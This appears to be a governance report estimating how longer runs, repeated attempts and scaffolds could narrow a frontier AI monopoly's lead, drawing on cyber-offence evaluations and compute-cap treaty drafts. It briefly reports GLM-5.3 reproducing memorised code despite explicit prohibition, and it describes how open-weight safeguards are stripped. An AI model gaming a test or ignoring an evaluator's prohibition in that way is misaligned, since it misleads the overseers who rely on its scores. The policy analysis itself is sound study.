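# How far longer runs and agent scaffolds could raise the capability of AI models outside a frontier monopoly

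## The question, and what counts as a gain without training

Under a frontier AI monopoly, only one project, national or international, may train the most capable AI models, and everyone else faces a ban on large training runs. States, companies, research groups and individuals outside the project still have the models that existed when the ban began, and computer chips to run them on. They can get more out of both by letting a model work longer on a task, having it try the task many times, giving it tools, or wrapping it in better software. None of this is training, so the ban does not cover it. The question is how far it could raise the capability of AI outside the monopoly, and how much it would narrow the monopoly's lead.

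No such monopoly exists, but several have been proposed. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single, highly secure facility with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, and a worldwide moratorium on all other training runs above a set amount of computation. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the project is a coalition of democracies in which the United States holds 52% of the votes, and members agree to stop frontier training everywhere else. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a treaty that caps everyone's training and considers a common global project as one way out of it, with the cap still binding all other actors. In this report, the authorised project is the one body allowed to train frontier models, and an excluded actor is anyone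 under the ban, from a rival state to a hobbyist.

The reason for wanting a monopoly is that a project with no close rival would have time to stop and study a worrying model. Finke writes that in the present race, several developers want, or claim to want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake them. Forethought sees great value even in pauses of a few months each, and would have the project fund training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, to put it decisively ahead. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* acknowledges that it is a little paradoxical to speed up early in order to be able to slow down later.

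How much time is enough depends on the plan. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives safety work about ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the lead, and two to nine months if a single company has only its own lead. Losing six months would be a minor setback in a ten-year plan but could use up the single company's entire lead.

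### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. A comparatively short program uses the weights to predict the next token in a text, typically a word or part of a word. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides the life of a model into three stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. In post-training, the developer adjusts them further, for instance by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to high-scoring outputs. At deployment, the weights stay fixed and people use the model.

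Training compute is the computation used in the first two stages, and inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. The usual unit for both is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The developer pays for training once, while each task adds an inference cost. Whoever runs the model decides how much to spend on inference.

That decision matters much more for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, than it did for models that answered straight away. Ord reproduces a chart that OpenAI published with o1, an early reasoning model. It shows that o1's score on a difficult mathematics benchmark rises with more reinforcement learning in post-training and with more computation on each question. A ban on large training runs rules out the largest amounts of reinforcement learning, but anyone with a copy of a suitable model and some chips can still use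 more computation on each question.

A user's position on the second curve depends on the token budget, which is the most text that the model may read and write on one attempt at a task. Beyond some point, called the plateau, extra tokens add almost nothing. Ord notes that getting past the plateau takes substantial research and engineering.

Some of that engineering goes into scaffolds, which are ordinary software around the model. A scaffold calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, keeps its notes during a long job, and checks its output. Checking requires something that reliably shows whether an attempt succeeded, such as a test suite for a computer program or a formal proof in mathematics. One success in a hundred attempts is enough if a good checker can identify it, but otherwise somebody still has to find the right answer.

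An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall the copies. A time horizon measures a model's capability by how long tasks take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may take ten minutes or a day on each.

### Where training begins

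A gain is training-free if the model's weights do not change. Gains from longer reasoning, repeated attempts, search through possible solutions, tools, changes to the prompt, and scaffolds all qualify. This includes scaffolds that keep a growing notebook of lessons from past failures, although the system as a whole will look to its user as if it is learning.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is a good illustration. Ord reports that the finished network, choosing moves directly, played at 3,055 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, which is about professional level. With a search procedure that looked ahead through possible continuations, the same network reached 5,185, far beyond any human player. Anyone with a copy of the network and enough chips could gain those 2,130 points without training. Producing the network did take training, in which the developers kept updating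 its weights over 40 days and 29 million games of self-play. Go is an unusually favorable case for search because its rules determine who won, while most work that people care about has no such clear test of success.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), contains the most detailed text of a ban. It would halt frontier training for everybody, and it lists a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt. Its definition of a training run covers any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting.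 This is very nearly the boundary between training-free gains and other gains.

The draft agreement caps new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of a model that predates the agreement at 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from inspectors. Running existing models stays legal, but owners must keep any chip cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in a declared facility, where inspectors can tell whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.

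Scher and colleagues stopped there because they judged that nobody can prevent people from using weights that are already public, and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive than controls on training. But their position depends on the halt coming before anyone trains a model that could cause catastrophic harm simply by running. After that, they write, governance must cover inference too. Whether a model could cause such harm depends on how it is run as well as on its weights. A model that looked harmless on short runs when the ban began might no longer look harmless with a thousand times the token budget and a good scaffold. Ord gives a hypothetical case in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷. In a case like that, a model below a training cap could perform as well as one above it.

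Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation all change a model's weights, so none of them counts as a gain without training. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger system or one that takes more compute to run. In the version Ord discusses, a model uses long runs to produce better answers than it gives right away, and a second model then learns to give those better answers directly. AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating these two steps. Ord thought it far from clear that repeating them would work for language models, since progress might stop early or each step might need a larger model than the last.

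Some of these gains are cheap, which is awkward for a ban. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed what they call post-training enhancements. Some of these, such as prompting and scaffolds, involve no training, but others do, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser. They compared the methods by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, every method surveyed had a one-time cost below 10% of the cost of pre-training, and often below 0.1%.

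Those percentages can be compared with the limits in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues use a figure of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. A method that needed 0.1% of that would use 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, half the level at which anybody would need approval. They estimate that 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in around a week, so the method would take three or four days on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. A method that needed 10% would use 5 × 10²³ FLOP, five times the cap on further training.

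So a ban on large runs stops post-training only when it uses a lot of compute. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would also keep improving what a fixed amount of training compute can achieve, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research into algorithms. An estimate confined to training-free gains is therefore a lower bound, since excluded actors could add whatever they gain from a few days of fine-tuning.

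Two cases are hard to classify as gains with or without training. The first is a model's ability to use a long run well, which comes partly from post-training. Ord presumes that a model would need additional reinforcement learning to prepare it for inference scaling. An excluded actor who already has a reasoning model can therefore use longer runs without further training, while one with an older model may have to train it first. The second case is a scaffold that includes a small model trained to judge the main model's answers. The main model's weights are unchanged, but someone had to train the judge. It seems most sensible to count the judge as part of the scaffold if excluded actors can download it, and as low-compute training if they have to make it themselves.

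### Two meanings of "lead"

People use "lead" for two quantities that can move in opposite directions. The frontier gap is the number of months since the authorised project first had a system as good as the excluded actors' current best. The safe period does not depend on the project's own progress. It is the time until excluded actors reach the danger threshold, a fixed level of capability at which a system could cause the harm that the monopoly exists to prevent.

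As an example with invented numbers, suppose the danger threshold is a time horizon of 64 hours. On the day the ban starts, the project's best system has a horizon of 16 hours and the excluded actors' best has 8. The project doubles its horizon every 3 months, and analysts expect the excluded actors to double theirs every 12 months through gradual improvements. During the first year, a better scaffold spreads among the excluded actors and gives them one extra doubling.

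| | Start of the ban | One year on: forecast | One year on: actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised project's horizon | 16 hours | 256 hours | 256 hours |
| Excluded actors' horizon | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Frontier gap | 3 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Safe period remaining | 36 months | 24 months | 12 months |

Over the year, the frontier gap tripled from 3 months to 9, but the safe period fell from 36 months to 12. Half of that fall was due to the year that passed, and the other half was due to the scaffold. A minister who watched only the frontier gap would miss the fall and think the monopoly was going very well.

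The scaffold's single doubling took 3 months off the frontier gap but 12 months off the forecast safe period, because a doubling takes the project 3 months and the excluded actors 12. So the more a ban slows excluded actors down, the more months each one-off training-free gain will take off the safe period.

The frontier gap matters most if the fear is that a rival will overtake the project, or that attackers will have better systems than defenders. If the fear is that some group will use a model to help make a pathogen, the safe period matters more, because the project's being two years ahead does not by itself make that group's model less dangerous. The safe period is also the better guide to how long the project can safely pause, since it does not depend on what the project does meanwhile. Figures for the distance between countries are usually frontier gaps. Finke assumes that American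 models are around 7 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that figure alone is not enough to work out when Chinese models would reach a given danger threshold.

### The order of the estimate

The estimate starts with the models that excluded actors already hold, since every later gain builds on one of them. It then covers the returns to longer runs and repeated attempts, followed by the returns to tools and scaffolds. These are hard to separate because longer runs often need a scaffold to be useful. A gain on programming tasks may not carry over to the capabilities that people fear, so the estimate checks those capabilities separately. It then considers cost, where Ord argues that heavy inference bills make open and stolen weights somewhat less valuable to anyone who wants to use them at scale. The last step converts the gain that excluded actors can afford into months, once for the frontier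 gap and once for the safe period.

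## Establish which models excluded actors already hold

On the day the ban starts, an excluded actor may already have a model that it downloaded, trained itself, or stole. A hobbyist or a small criminal group will have whatever models are free to download. A large AI company that the ban shuts out will have its own best models, which may be nearly as good as the authorised project's. A state with good hackers might have a stolen copy of the project's model.

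### Downloaded, home-trained and stolen weights

Downloads are the only source open to everybody, and taking down the original file does not remove the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that people can strip out the safeguards, pass copies on, and run the model on private systems that nobody monitors. The developer of a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's own service, can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists manipulative prompts.

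The developer's last chance to act is therefore before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

A ban on large training runs would make models that people have already downloaded harder to replace. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, all open-weight models. These figures are four to six times the cap that Scher and colleagues would put on new training runs. Their draft treaty would make it illegal to repeat those runs but would still let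 anyone use the resulting models.

Barred developers would start from a better position. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 152. If an authorised project had grown out of OpenAI at that point, three barred American companies would have held models within about four points of GPT-5.5 Pro. The uncertainty ranges of the four American models' scores overlap.

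Stolen weights are the hardest to quantify. A successful thief starts with the same model as the victim, and a theft after the ban began would add a newer model to a stock that analysts had assumed was fixed. Measurements of how far open-weight models trail the frontier don't account for theft, so I would treat it as a separate scenario with its own probability rather than include it in an average lag.

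### How far open-weight models trail

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model lags is to find the earliest closed model that did as well and count the months between their releases. This gives the lag at one level of capability. For example, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on an index run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. That matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open-weight model would take to get from 51 to 60.

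The table uses this kind of comparison for AISI and CAISI, which ran separate tests. It also includes Epoch's average and a figure from the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Opus is Anthropic's line of large models, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
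|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, same tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Lyptus, cyber time horizons | Open models | Closed frontier | 5.7 months |
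| Epoch AI, general index | Best available since January 2026 | Closed frontier, on average | 4 months |

AISI's narrow tasks each test a specific skill, at four levels from a technically minded novice to an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at a task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept up with the closed models from four months earlier at all four levels. The same models also matched each other when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens, so the lag does not seem to result from short runs.

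The simulated network tests whether a model can complete a long attack on its own. It has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that was itself behind the frontier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. This matters here because a better scaffold might well help with planning but would do much less for missing skill.

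Lyptus estimated models' cyber time horizons using 291 tasks, with the help of ten professional security experts. The best closed models had a 50% horizon of about three hours, and their horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models lagged by 5.7 months, or about one doubling, so their horizon was perhaps an hour and a half.

Lags also differ between skills. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so an analyst cannot use the four-month cyber lag to estimate the lag for biological weapons.

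More recent tests cover stronger open-weight and closed models. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the same 32-step network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs, whereas the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. On a separate benchmark of 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of the flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. The best open-weight model had improved a good deal within weeks but was still well short of the frontier.

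Irregular, an AI security research firm, then tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, as Help Net Security reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, though completing a scenario once is a generous standard for success. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 had done best on short, bounded tasks. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3, though this is only a loose comparison.

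Vals AI, an evaluation company, found a smaller gap in November 2026. It compared a DeepSeek model with OpenAI's Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, in two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying WIRED's reporting, Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek 73%. In the harder scenario, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's, Daybreak met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. The Geek describes the headline figures as averages over the two scenarios. If so, DeepSeek was slightly ahead in the easier one, at about 78% to 75%. I would give these results less weight than those from AISI and CAISI because they are second-hand, cover only two scenarios, and don't measure the gap in months.

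Even so, the pattern fits the other tests. Open-weight models come close to the best closed ones on short tasks and fall behind when a task requires a long chain of dependent steps. Long runs and scaffolds are supposed to help with such tasks, so gains that need no further training might be larger where open-weight models are now weakest. The results so far do not establish this, because a model can also stall for lack of skill.

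### What a published score already includes

A model's published score already includes some of the gains from longer runs, repeated attempts and scaffolds, so only the unused part is left to add. The baseline error is to add all the known gains to that score, which counts some of them twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a time horizon of 2 hours with 1 million tokens, 4 hours with 10 million and 5 hours with 100 million. Longer runs can then multiply its horizon by 2.5, starting from the 1-million-token result. An analyst who takes the 4-hour figure from one source and the multiplier from another would get 10 hours instead of 5, because the 4-hour figure already includes most of the gain from longer runs.

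Z.ai's published score for GLM-5.3 on one exploit benchmark already includes the effects of a scaffold, long runs and repeated attempts. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, at maximum reasoning effort and with up to 300 rounds of interaction per task, and credited it with everything it achieved on a task across three passes. An excluded actor who downloads the weights, finds a good scaffold and tries each task three times may only reproduce that score.

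Independent tests also include such help. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a separate test of finding and repairing software flaws, ran every model in the same simple scaffold, and Kimi K3 used an average of 4.7 million tokens per test. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each network run. Lyptus's three-hour horizon comes from a budget of only 2 million tokens, which leaves more room for improvement, since one of the models did much better with a larger budget. Each starting score should therefore be listed with its token budget, the number of attempts and how the tester combined them, and the tools and scaffold used.

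A model's score can also be too high because the model remembers the code it is tested on. To test whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities, Irregular planted them in open-source code. Models have often seen such code in training, and a model that remembers the original can spot what has changed. Help Net Security reported that, in a review of the transcripts, recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. In some runs it gave the model an early clue, but in others it only supported something the model had already found, so the share of successes that depended on it may be lower. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is in the model's weights. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even though Irregular had explicitly prohibited it from doing so.

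This was a different test from the one with 13 scenarios, so it does not invalidate the three successes there. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so memorisation casts more doubt on the absolute capability of both kinds of model than on the lag between them.

A test by the Israeli company A Security gives some evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. As Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, A Security generated new web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86% per run. Both matched or beat all five closed models tested, from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But A Security ran the models inside its own system of four agents, which gave each model the same 100 leads to follow up, so the results do not show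 that a model could have planned a long attack itself.

Other features of a test can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI says that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune prompts or anything else to suit them. Someone with a strong motive and a few months could do that tuning. Any improvement from better prompts or a better scaffold is part of the training-free gain, so an analyst who also adds it to the baseline would count it twice.

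Refusals cause a similar problem for closed models. CyberBench counts a refusal as a failure. Kimi K3 scored 75% and OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra only 41%, probably more because of safeguards than ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55%, while a version listed as "CVP" scored 75%. Someone who read the lag off this table could conclude that open-weight models had overtaken the frontier. A barred developer would not face this obstacle with its own model, since it controls the safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI avoided much of the problem in the Kimi K3 comparison by testing the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

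### Why the lag would change under a ban

These lags were measured when everybody was training models, and they were already changing. AISI found a lag of 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4–7 months in 2026. Epoch's estimate rose from an average of 3 months to 4. AISI adds that its 2026 result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

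If a ban stops outside training, excluded actors are limited to the models they already hold while the authorised project keeps advancing. A frontier gap of 4 months at the start of the ban would grow to 16 months a year later if excluded actors made no improvements. Gains that need no training, such as those from longer runs and agent scaffolds, would offset some of that growth. Assuming the gap stays at 4 months would ignore the effect of stopping excluded actors' training.

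How much excluded actors' models could still improve depends on what the ban covers. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after releasing GLM-5.2. In a statement quoted by noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that both models use the same base model and that all the improvement came from post-training. A ban that covered only new base models would not have prevented this improvement. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would have prohibited the post-training if it took more than 10²³ FLOP, but might have allowed it otherwise.

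Open-weight developers may also have been catching up by training their models on the outputs of frontier models, which is called distillation. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about how far Chinese companies depend on distillation. If they depend on it heavily, an authorised project that kept its new models from outside users would cut off one of their main sources of progress. Selling access to everyone would leave that source open to anyone willing to break the ban on training.

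An estimate of the safe period starts from what the models excluded actors already hold can do on the day of the ban, with a known budget and scaffold, rather than from how many months those models lag behind the frontier. For Kimi K3, the starting point would be its results on AISI's simulated network, where it reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed every step in one of ten runs, using 100 million tokens per run.

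## Measure what longer runs and repeated attempts add

Anyone with a trained model can spend more inference compute on a task in two ways. They can raise the token budget for a single attempt, which gives the model room to explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. Researchers call this serial scaling. Or they can start many independent attempts and keep whichever succeeds, which is called parallel scaling. Both use the same supply of chips, so a budget of 100 million tokens can go to one long run or to ten runs of 10 million.

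Current models depend heavily on working through a problem in text. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated that GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 3 minutes when it had to answer with no written reasoning, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 62 minutes. Models from a couple of months earlier had horizons of about three hours on Lyptus's cyber tasks, where they could reason and use tools. The tasks were different, so the ratio between the two figures does not mean much, but ordinary use of a model clearly includes a good deal of inference compute already.

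### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance, and a hundred give 99.4%. If p is 1%, a hundred attempts give 63%.

Work on this subject usually starts from two 2024 papers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues studied repeated sampling, which means drawing many answers from one model. Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how best to allocate a fixed amount of inference compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that a smaller model can outperform a larger one on difficult reasoning tasks when the compute is allocated well. According to the same survey, such gains depend on the task and on the method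 of searching and checking. The models tested in 2024 are too old for their numbers to be much use in an estimate now.

In practice, repetition usually adds much less than the formula predicts. The formula is correct for a single task with a fixed p and a fresh start on each attempt, but published success rates are averages over many tasks, and using an average as p can overstate the gain. For example, three models could each succeed on 20% of their attempts across a benchmark. Ten attempts per task would raise the score to 89% for a model with a 20% chance on every task, but only to 50% for a model with a 40% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. A model that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others would stay at 20%. When attempts keep failing for the same reason, such as a missing piece of knowledge, p for that task is close to zero and repetition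 adds very little.

The formula also counts a success whether or not anybody can recognise it. A hundred attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, produce about five right answers and 95 wrong ones, so picking one at random still gives a 5% chance of being right. Even a checker that wrongly accepts only 5% of wrong answers will pass four or five of them along with the five right ones, leaving about a 50% chance of choosing correctly.

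In some tasks a failed attempt also makes the next one harder. A real target might notice a failed attack, whereas AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so a model can fail nine times and start again under the same conditions.

### What larger budgets added on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) studied 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. It tested six of them, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. HealthBench grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria. SWE-Bench Pro covers software engineering, and TerminalBench covers work on a command line.

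For cyber, they reused AISI's earlier results on two further benchmarks. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In these challenges, the player proves a break-in by retrieving hidden text. Five models had attempted the 32-step simulated network with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When the running text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary, so a run could continue for millions of tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if another model judged that it kept submitting the same answer. Each model ran five times on each task under each set of conditions. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately avoided a more elaborate scaffold, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what longer runs can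 achieve.

The table gives the average gain from the largest budget that other testers typically use to the largest that McFadyen and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Increase | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 points |
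| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 points |

The gain is the same on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but for different reasons. On HealthBench, 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference, and all six models reached their plateau within the usual budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already large, and the experiment less than doubled it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) starts from a lower baseline and reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of the benefit of longer runs on SWE-Bench Pro therefore seems to come before 16 million tokens, so published scores from tests with that budget already include most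 of the benefit.

Readers often can't tell what a published score includes. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for these benchmarks and found no stated token limit in 42 of them.

The FrontierMath result is less reliable than it looks because it rests on only 12 problems. The average gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The problems are also public, so newer models may have trained on them.

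All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as having plateaued when its success rate at the end of the tested range rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is 0.3 points for the last doubling. With five runs at each of 71 challenges, two extra successes out of 355 over that doubling would be enough for a model to count as still improving.

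AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a joint study with Irregular, found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million therefore gains about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any model solved them. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, or a little over 5 points per doubling. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

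An earlier AISI study compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no observed plateau, and required no special skill from the person running the model. But at a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose nearly sixfold, from 1.7 with GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Ten times the tokens therefore improved results much less than 18 months of model progress did.

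### Feedback, and one run against ten

McFadyen and colleagues ran the five main benchmarks under two conditions. In one, the scaffold reported after each submission whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other, the scaffold confirmed only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded.

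Even the gains without feedback depend on a checker. The scoring gave the model credit if any of its submissions was right, even if the model could not identify which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. In a small trial, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so an imperfect checker may be good enough for some work.

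Feedback of this kind is realistic for code, because anyone can run the program and see whether it passes its tests, but much less so for the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Someone with an open question of that sort has no answer key, so they could expect closer to 9.3 points than 25.2, and probably less than 9.3. AISI also expects weaker gains where feedback is absent, slow or noisy, which matters for biology.

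A lenient marker could also produce false successes when a model makes up to 999 submissions. A language model marked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, so McFadyen and colleagues re-marked a sample with two stronger models. The original marker had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 0.5% chance of a false success in ten attempts and 4.9% in a hundred. Those figures are too small to explain the gains.

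McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones by dividing the full budget for each benchmark among ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. Average success was higher with ten attempts, rising from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench. It rose by 6.3 percentage points on TerminalBench and by 2.8 points each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

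Splitting a token budget across several attempts helps only if each attempt is long enough to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts overtook a single run at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they overtook it only at a total between 23 million and 30 million tokens, and the single run did better with smaller budgets.

SWE-Bench Pro is also a good check on the formula. One long run succeeded 67.3% of the time and ten shorter runs 70.1%. Each shorter run had only a tenth of the tokens, so its chance of success was presumably lower than 67.3%. But the formula gives 70.1% only if that chance was 11%. AISI's figure of about 25% for a tenfold increase suggests that it was above 40%. At that rate the formula predicts more than 99%, so the ten runs must have failed largely on the same tasks.

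A few medium-length runs sometimes work better than one long run or many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared ways of spending 100 million tokens on a shape-packing puzzle where a solution can always be improved a little. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. This is because a coding agent learns from its own work at first, but after the scaffold has summarised its notes a few times, it improves no faster than it would through independent fresh starts. Expert human contestants kept improving faster than that. An excluded actor who lets one run go on for as long as possible may therefore waste a good part of the budget, and would need to experiment to find the best length for each kind of task.

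### From token budgets to time horizons

Percentage points on a benchmark are hard to relate to a lead measured in months, so the later steps of the estimate use time horizons. Budget elasticity measures how the time horizon changes with the token budget. If multiplying the budget by m multiplies the horizon by mᵉ, the elasticity is e. With two measurements, e equals the logarithm of the ratio of the horizons divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the budgets.

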